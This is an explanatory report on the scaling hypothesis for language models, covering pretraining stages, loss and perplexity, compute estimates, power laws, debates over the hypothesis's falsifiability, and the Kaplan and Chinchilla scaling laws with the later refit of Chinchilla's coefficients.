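# The scaling hypothesis: whether AI abilities grow with compute during pretraining

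## How language models are trained and measured

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger neural networks, trained on more data with more computing power, will keep becoming more capable across a wider range of tasks, without a new design for each one. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called parameters, which are set during training.

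### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The parameters start at random values. The training program feeds in long passages of web text, code and scientific writing, and at every position the model outputs its probabilities for the next token. The program compares these with the token that follows in the text, then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have made that token more probable. One such adjustment, based on a large batch of text, is called a training step. Because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, nobody has to label the data, and it can run to trillions of tokens.

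*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete record of how language models are trained. It describes six models, the largest with roughly 375 billion parameters. Pretraining that model took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. According to the team, pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and general language ability. It also uses most of the compute, meaning the arithmetic operations that training requires.

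In mid-training, the model still predicts the next token, but on more carefully selected text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. During this stage, its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from about 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes mid-training on whole code repositories, proposed code changes, commit histories and build logs, with only a small share of agent records.

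*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and treats it as a separate phase between pretraining and the training that follows. Since the training objective does not change, it is equally reasonable to count mid-training as the last part of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, groups the two together as base-model training. This consists of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and 50 or 100 billion more to extend the context window.

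Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever prompt it is given. The program running the model picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may produce "Paris" or a second geography question, because such questions often appear in lists on the web. People therefore prompt base models with the opening of a document whose most likely continuation is what they want, such as a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one.

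Fine-tuning changes this behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses that people or other models have written. The computation is much the same as in pretraining, but training on these examples makes a reply the most likely continuation of a request. The model learns a format and a style, and often some skill at the tasks in the examples.

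In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model generates the training material itself. It attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and an update makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. K2-Horizon was trained on tasks in settings such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine and a conversation with a simulated user. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things.

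The order of these later stages, together called post-training, varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of responses in which one is preferable, then RL. For its largest model, the K2 Team first used RL to train five specialised copies, then merged them by combining their parameters, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. One version of OLMo 3 had RL applied straight to the base model, without training on examples in between. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, summarises the usual division of labour: pretraining gives the model knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it. How far this is true is disputed.

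Throughout training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, mainly so that a run that goes wrong can restart from the last good copy. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, or every 8.4 billion tokens for its largest model, and kept a subset permanently. Checkpoints also let researchers test a model from partway through training and find out when a given ability appeared.

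### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

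If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8, the three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their mean is 0.77. The loss is larger when the model gives the correct token a lower probability, and it rises steeply as that probability nears zero.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a perplexity of 250,624 and a loss of 12.4. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the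 irreducible loss.

Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent because each can be calculated from the other, and describes pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with probability 0.5, two bits for one with probability 0.25 and about a third of a bit for one with probability 0.8, so the three words above would take 3.3 bits. Companies measure this loss on the base model, and Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on the RL stage.

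### Which losses can be compared

A low loss means little on text that the model saw in training. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that test data is kept apart because a network could memorise its training data and give perfect answers there, with no guarantee that it would work on anything new. Developers of language models therefore test them on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI compared 13 of its base models on a held-out part of its own codebase. Outside researchers cannot remove text from a company's training data, but they can wait for new text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured models on material that appeared after the training data for all of them ended.

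Two models' losses may not be comparable even on the same held-out text, usually because the models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Loss is averaged per token, and tokenizers can cut the same passage into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a passage is 100 bytes long (a plain English letter takes up one byte). Model A's tokenizer cuts it into 25 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.0 per token, for a total of 50. Model B's tokenizer cuts it into 20 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.4 per token, for a total of 48. Model B predicted the passage better despite its higher loss per token. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias of token-level perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

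The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, about a quarter the size of the others', and it splits the same text into more tokens. The K2 Team therefore had to lengthen that model's context window in one stage from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens to avoid cutting documents short.

The common correction is to divide by bytes instead of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives bits per byte as the loss multiplied by the number of tokens, then divided by the number of bytes and by ln 2, which converts natural logarithms into bits. Model A scores 0.72 bits per byte and model B scores 0.69, which correctly ranks B as the better model. Many researchers regard this measure as neutral between tokenizers, though *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calls that a myth.

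The loss also depends on the test text. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so a loss of 1.0 on computer code and a loss of 1.0 on novels are different achievements. The training data matter too, because a model trained mostly on code will do well on a test made of code without necessarily being better at anything else. For this reason, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than loss to rank small models they had trained on datasets from different years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers tokenizers, datasets and training methods together a serious obstacle to comparing models from different companies. Comparing models within one family is safer, provided the tokenizer and the test text stay the same.

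### Loss and benchmark scores

Tests like those of Patel and Han are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass certain checks. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. It depends only on whether the answers are correct, unlike loss, which is averaged over every token of a text, including commas and the second halves of common words.

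Loss and ability can therefore move separately. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.34. If further training raises the right option to 0.36 and lowers the wrong one to 0.30, the loss on that answer falls only from 1.20 to 1.02, but the score for the question goes from zero to full marks. If training then raises the right option to 0.90, the loss drops to 0.11 and the score doesn't change. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never outputs it. A single Z in the test text makes this model's perplexity infinite, although it might be extremely capable in every other respect. How closely loss and ability are related in real models is an empirical question.

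### Compute

Developers can estimate the compute of a training run from two numbers: the parameters, N, and the training tokens, D. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. The total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The nominally 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has 32.2 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and was pretrained on 21.92 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 6 × 32.2 billion × 21.92 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²⁴, operations. This estimate omits some operations, such as those that relate the tokens of a passage to one another, which take a growing share of the work as passages get longer.

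Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only some of their parameters are active for any one token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, so the advertised size can be a poor guide to the compute used in pretraining. The K2 Team trained a sparse model with 36 billion parameters, about 4.7 billion of them active per token, on the same data as the 32-billion model. Its pretraining took around 6.1 × 10²³ operations, a seventh as many as the 32-billion model's.

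### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. When the output y falls as the input x grows, it has the form

y = a × x^(−b)

where a and b are constants and b is the exponent. The K2 Team found one in its small trial runs. The best learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters, fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of parameters. The exponent there is 0.5, so a model four times as large needs a learning rate half as high.

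Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b × log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Researchers therefore plot such data on logarithmic axes, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If the points fall on a straight line, a power law describes them, and extending the line gives a prediction for larger inputs. The prediction holds only if the same relation continues beyond the data.

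What a power law implies in practice depends heavily on the exponent. To cut y by a given proportion, one must multiply x by a fixed factor, and that factor grows very quickly as the exponent shrinks:

| Exponent b | Increase in input for a 10% cut in y | Increase in input to halve y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.05 | 8.2 times | about 1 million times |

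The factors also multiply. With an exponent of 0.05, the first 10% cut takes 8.2 times the original input, the second brings the total to 68 times, and the third to about 556 times. On logarithmic axes these cuts look like equal steps down a gentle slope, but each one takes several times more additional input than all the earlier ones together. When y cannot fall below some floor, as with the irreducible loss, the formula includes a constant term and the line flattens as it nears the floor. Researchers fit formulas of this kind to the loss of language models and call them scaling laws.

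## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is a claim about what a model will be able to do, whereas a scaling law predicts the model's loss. The best-known statement of the hypothesis is in Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had just announced. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" starts from an architecture (the arrangement of computations inside a network) that works on many kinds of data and keeps working as it grows. Branwen claims that if developers train ever larger versions of it on enough varied data, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. On this view, developers don't have to design a component for arithmetic or for reasoning.

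Branwen contrasted this with a "weak scaling hypothesis" and, as an outsider interpreting DeepMind's research, attributed that view to DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. On that view, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a brain-like system, such as long-term memory or exploration, and scale then makes each part better.

Later authors use "weak" and "strong" differently. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) defines the weak form as the claim only that loss on held-out text falls as a power of compute, and the strong form as the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against*, a set of notes from 2026, instead defines the strong form as the claim that more scale plus suitable post-training will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with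 roughly the full range of human abilities. Its weak form is that scale will keep helping but AGI needs a new architecture or training objective. Someone who expects larger models to keep gaining new abilities, but to stop short of AGI, holds the strong form in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's sense and the weak form in the sense of the notes. This report uses Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's definitions from here on, because they are the most useful for weighing evidence: they separate a claim about loss from a claim about ability.

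### The bitter lesson and GPT-2

The idea is older than GPT-3. In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods able to use more computation outperform methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes built-in knowledge look like the only way to improve performance. But computation becomes far cheaper within slightly more time than a typical project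 takes, and general methods then perform better.

In the same year, OpenAI researchers gave a reason to think that next-token prediction might be such a method. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a news story may quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model has to translate to predict the English well. Training a model specifically to translate would use the same prediction error, counted only over the English words, so a model that predicted the whole passage as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Nobody knew whether training would get anywhere near that point in practice.

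OpenAI trained four models, ranging from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion (GPT-2), on text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In one of the tests, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read the earlier sentences. With no training on the task, the four models scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%. Larger models scored higher, but on this test each doubling in size added less than the one before.

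### GPT-3

GPT-3 was a direct test of whether the gains would continue. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 and trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. By the 6 × N × D estimate, the largest took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train, 1,400 times as many as the smallest. That was very large for 2020, but it is about a thirteenth of the pretraining compute of the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model.

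The researchers gave the models every task as text in the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained only an instruction. The one-shot setting added one solved example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout.

The loss kept to its power law, with at most a slight departure, over a further hundredfold increase in compute. The test scores were more surprising. A recent doubling of model size had raised the score on LAMBADA by only 1.5 percentage points, and some researchers had argued from this that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76% zero-shot and 86% few-shot, compared with a previous best of 68%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 71% few-shot, while an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for such questions scored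 50%, or 61% with extra pretraining aimed at question answering. GPT-3 also got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10%. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, so the model was probably doing some kind of calculation.

These results persuaded people because a single model had produced all of them. Until then, a strong score on a new language task had usually required fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples. Larger models also benefited more from seeing examples in the prompt, which suggested that they were better at picking up a task as well as knowing more. Branwen had expected the curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters and changed position when they did not. Others took longer to come around. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*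 (2022), Branwen recalls that the first consensus was disappointment at moderate gains from a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were calling the result obvious.

GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, gave grounds for disappointment. It averaged 71.8 few-shot, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0 and BERT-Large, a much older model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, pointed out that BERT-Large is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. Either prompting hid most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, reached scores similar to GPT-3's with models several orders of magnitude smaller. They rewrote the inputs as fill-in-the-blank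 questions that included a task description, and trained the models on them.

Both comparisons set a model tuned for each task against GPT-3, which was not tuned for any of them, so they don't explain how GPT-3 can do so many tasks. They do show that many of its individual scores did not require its size. nost also identified a bias in the few-shot evidence. A prompt tests both whether a model can work out the intended task and whether it can do it. Larger models improve at both, but readers tend to attribute the whole gain to greater ability at the task itself.

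### Why prediction might require understanding

Branwen explains the link between loss and ability with the "pretraining thesis". The example is a model that predicts English one character at a time, with its loss measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning that *e* is common, *z* is rare and spaces come every few letters lowers this to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words occur together lowers it to just under 3. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and between 1 and 2, a few sentences at a time can pass as human. People score about 0.7. The intermediate figures are rough and come from Branwen's experience of watching small models train.

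As the loss falls, the remaining errors get rarer and need more knowledge to fix. Always matching "he" or "she" to the person, instead of picking at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago lowers it by less than 0.0001 bits. A model therefore learns most of what people would call reasoning during the last small reductions in loss, and it would have to learn this reasoning to predict text as well as a person does.

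Branwen found this argument logically sound but unconvincing on its own. The last reductions in loss might need more text than exists, an impossibly large model, or a different architecture. A model might also keep learning facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen was persuaded when an affordable increase in scale produced abilities anyone could see. Branwen wrote that the loss fell by about half, from GPT-2's 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was nearer a quarter. If anything, this correction helps Branwen's case, since the new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

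### Claims that resemble the scaling hypothesis

A scaling law could hold exactly even if models improved only at predicting commas and celebrity names. The weak form of the hypothesis would then be true and the strong form false.

The bitter lesson is a generalisation about the history of AI research. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that scale, and does not mention language models or pretraining. The lesson could be right even if next-token prediction stopped improving and another general method replaced it. Sutton wanted agents that can make discoveries rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on human writing looks much like the second kind.

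The claim that scale alone will lead to human-level AI goes further than the scaling hypothesis. Branwen's essay makes both claims, calling scale the secret of AGI. But abilities could grow with compute overall and still level off below human level in some areas, or grow so slowly that nobody could pay for the compute needed to reach it. Brown and colleagues, whose results did most to spread the hypothesis, thought that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and suggested adding reinforcement learning, objectives learned from people, and images.

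Developers now also use compute for RL and for having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Either can raise scores without any change to pretraining. A new model that beats its predecessor may have had more pretraining compute, better data, more RL and longer reasoning, and only the first is directly relevant to the scaling hypothesis. Comparisons within a family, such as GPT-3's eight models, isolate the effect of pretraining compute much better because the models differ in little except size.

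### Four premises

The case for scaling pretraining rests on four premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow.
2. Lower loss brings greater and broader ability.
3. That ability is present in the base model, before any fine-tuning.
4. Data and compute can keep growing.

People draw several conclusions from this argument, and few of them need all of it.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
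|---|---|
| Developers can forecast the loss of a larger training run | Premise 1 |
| Larger pretrained models are more able than smaller ones | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that the model already has | Premise 3 |
| Pretraining will keep producing more able models | Premises 1, 2 and 4 |
| Scaling pretraining is enough for human-level AI | All four, plus gains that come fast enough and leave no human ability out of reach |

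The hypothesis depends least on premise 3. Even if RL creates abilities that the base model lacked, larger base models might still learn more from the same RL, in which case pretraining would still be worth scaling. But some of the final model's abilities would then come from RL, and a forecast based on pretraining compute alone would not account for them fully.

nost disagreed with the enthusiasts about how fast abilities would improve. nost accepted that loss would keep falling, and that a model which had learned every pattern in human text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, but neither point establishes how much compute each gain requires. The trend matters a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes 10 times the compute, but not at all if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. nost expected future models to automate routine language work without being smarter than GPT-3 in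 any important way, though nost no longer agreed with everything in the draft by the time it appeared. Current models do far more than routine language work, but their developers have added RL and thinking time as well as scale, so this success alone doesn't show how much came from pretraining.

### Whether the hypothesis can be proved wrong

Branwen calculated from GPT-3's scaling law that 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24. Branwen did not know which abilities this would bring, and knew of nobody who did. By December 2020, hardly any researchers had publicly predicted what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

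Rushing and Gomez-Lavin base their objection on this gap. They argue that the weak form is falsifiable, because a loss curve that went flat instead of following a power law would refute it. But they find it uninteresting, since people care about loss only for its supposed connection with ability. They think the strong form matters but can't be tested in the same way. Its supporters expect new abilities to arrive sharply and unpredictably, so the lack of a particular ability in one model doesn't count against it, because the next model might have that ability.

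The weak form is a little harder to refute than this suggests. Every scaling curve flattens as it nears the irreducible loss, so a researcher who estimates that loss after seeing the data can make the formula fit a good deal of flattening. The test is strict only if researchers fix the whole formula, including the irreducible loss, before they train the larger model.

The strong form of the hypothesis is hard to test, partly for a logical reason. No finite model can refute the claim that for every ability there is some amount of compute that produces it, because a larger amount always remains untried. A claim that a specific amount, such as 10²⁶ operations, will produce a given ability can be refuted. Not knowing which abilities will come next is a lesser obstacle. Someone could still predict that a model with 100 times the compute will solve at least half of a fixed set of varied tasks on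 which today's models score below 10%, without saying which half.

Several observations would then count against the strong form:

- Loss keeps falling on schedule across a large increase in compute, while scores on a broad set of unsaturated tests stay flat.
- The gains are confined to tasks that closely resemble the added training data, so that ability becomes greater without becoming broader.
- Small models match large ones on nearly everything once each has had equally careful prompting or fine-tuning.

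GPT-3's results show how easily people can explain such findings away. It scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and none of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. nost blamed the first failure on a poor prompt, and Branwen blamed much of the trouble with letters on the tokenizer, which hides spelling from the model. Both explanations are plausible, but if explanations like these are always available after the fact, no failure can count against the hypothesis. A testable version therefore has to specify in advance how testers will get the model to show its ability, along with the training recipe, the range of compute, the tasks and the smallest gain that would count as success. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions beforehand and use several kinds of score, since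 the choice of metric can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also argue that nobody has shown that language models' scores on different reasoning tests rise and fall together, as people's tend to. This pattern is the reason for treating the tests as measures of one underlying ability, so without evidence of it in models, a model's high IQ score may mean very little. This objection is harder to answer than their other one, and it is a serious problem for claims about a model's general intelligence. It has less force against predictions about particular tasks, such as whether a program passes its checks, and they agree that ability ultimately shows in reliable success at tasks.

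Supporters have sometimes risked making predictions. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen listed predictions in May 2022 and later marked them. Branwen calls one of them the most important mistake. It said that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, which does not bear on the hypothesis. Another prediction was a proper test of the strong form. It said that the largest vision models would come to resist adversarial examples, images subtly altered to fool them, with no special technique. In 2025 Branwen marked it "not yet proven", adding that researchers had abandoned the line of work, partly because the field had turned to small models. The prediction named no model size or score, so it was never clear what would have counted as failure.

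## How loss falls with parameters, data and compute

Researchers found power laws in neural networks before anyone had trained a large language model. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grow in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each dataset, each about twice as large as the one before, and looked for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data for each subset. This search was necessary because a model that is too small stops improving as data grow. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

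For models that predict the next word, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.066. Each doubling of the data lowered the loss by about 4%, so halving the loss would take roughly 39,000 times as much data. Existing theory suggested an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the loss took only four times or twice as much data. Two quite different network designs gave almost exactly the same exponent. Adding layers shifted the whole curve without changing the exponent, and so did changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. In models that predict one character at a time, a different optimizer lowered the loss by about 5% at every amount of data, the same improvement as using about 1.7 times as much data.

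The power law held only over a middle range. With very few training images, models did no better than guessing. With enough data, the team expected error to level off at an irreducible minimum, but none of the real tasks reached that point. The largest language models also had higher error than the power law predicted, until more careful tuning closed much of the gap. Such tuning is sensible engineering, but it makes the law harder to refute, because researchers can blame any departure on poor tuning.

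### Power laws for transformers

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended this work to parameters and compute. They mostly trained transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, on an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages, which contained 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding the embedding tables that convert tokens into numbers. A standard run took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, so it went through the full collection nearly six times.

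The loss followed a power law in each input as long as the other inputs were not holding it back:

| Input | Formula for the loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

Compute here is in petaflop-days, each 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A hundred times as much lowers the loss by 21%, and a thousand times by 29%. Compute has the smallest exponent because developers have to divide it between parameters and tokens, and ten times the compute is not enough to increase both tenfold.

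The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude, and it also fit GPT-3 well when OpenAI trained that model later that year. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days of compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.76, close to the 1.73 that Branwen used for the finished model, although GPT-3 was trained on a different mix of text.

The network's shape had little effect on loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model. Architecture did make a difference, though. LSTMs, an older kind of network, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not been trained on. Loss was higher there than on the training text, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved, so the gains were not limited to one collection.

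Kaplan and colleagues' most influential result was that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Over the next two years, developers built models of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

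Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the formulas could not all hold forever. With data growing so slowly, the loss from the compute formula would eventually drop below the lowest loss that the data formula allows. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has since taken about five times that much compute. The contradiction depended on their recommendation to increase data slowly, which turned out to be wrong.

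### Chinchilla

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes with each. Within each budget, a model twice as large was trained on half as many tokens.

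The final loss for each compute budget forms a valley when plotted against model size. Loss rises if the model is too small to make full use of its data, or so large that the budget runs out before it has seen enough text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find the best model size, then fitted a power law to the nine results. The best model size grew as C^0.49 and the amount of data as C^0.51, where C is compute. A separate analysis of the training curves gave 0.50 for both. On this evidence, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger.

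The team also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks towards zero as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Adding the terms assumes that a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model.

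The best split for a given budget follows from the formula. If a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1% to pay for it, the parameter term falls by about α% and the data term rises by about β%. At the lowest loss these changes cancel out, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives three power laws:

- N grows as C^(β/(α+β))
- D grows as C^(α/(α+β))
- L − E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β))

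If α and β are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They make it possible to compare Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, with Chinchilla, the model that the team trained to test its conclusions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
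| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Parameter term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (before rounding the terms) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's limited data added nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Making the model a quarter as large adds 0.031 to the loss, but the extra text removes 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 is almost a fifth of the most that scaling could have removed from Gopher's loss. Size alone achieved little for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. It took about 70% more compute than Gopher, yet the formula gives both models a loss of 1.99.

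Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test text. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and the team had no other models near that size. But Chinchilla was much smaller and used about the same compute, so its success is strong evidence that developers had been making their models too large for their data.

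### Refitting the Chinchilla data

The published coefficients don't quite match Chinchilla's split between parameters and data. At the best split, α times the parameter term should equal β times the data term. For Chinchilla the products are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that the model was too large and had too little data. Taken at face value, the formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, while the fixed-compute experiments gave about 20, the ratio that DeepMind used.

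Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason. The team, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart. They worked out model size and compute from the position of each point, and loss from its colour. Their best fit was

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, the two products are now both about 0.028, so the refitted formula gives roughly 20 tokens per parameter, as the fixed-compute experiments did.

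DeepMind's Chinchilla paper contained two errors. It rounded the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting program also stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. Early stopping also explains why the paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, whereas DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

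The refit more than halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher, from 0.057 to 0.026, with predicted losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. It also changes extrapolations beyond the data. Under the published coefficients, no model of any size trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, because the irreducible loss and the data term alone add up to 1.941, which is above Chinchilla's predicted loss. The refitted coefficients imply that a model with about 2 trillion parameters could match it using the same number of tokens.

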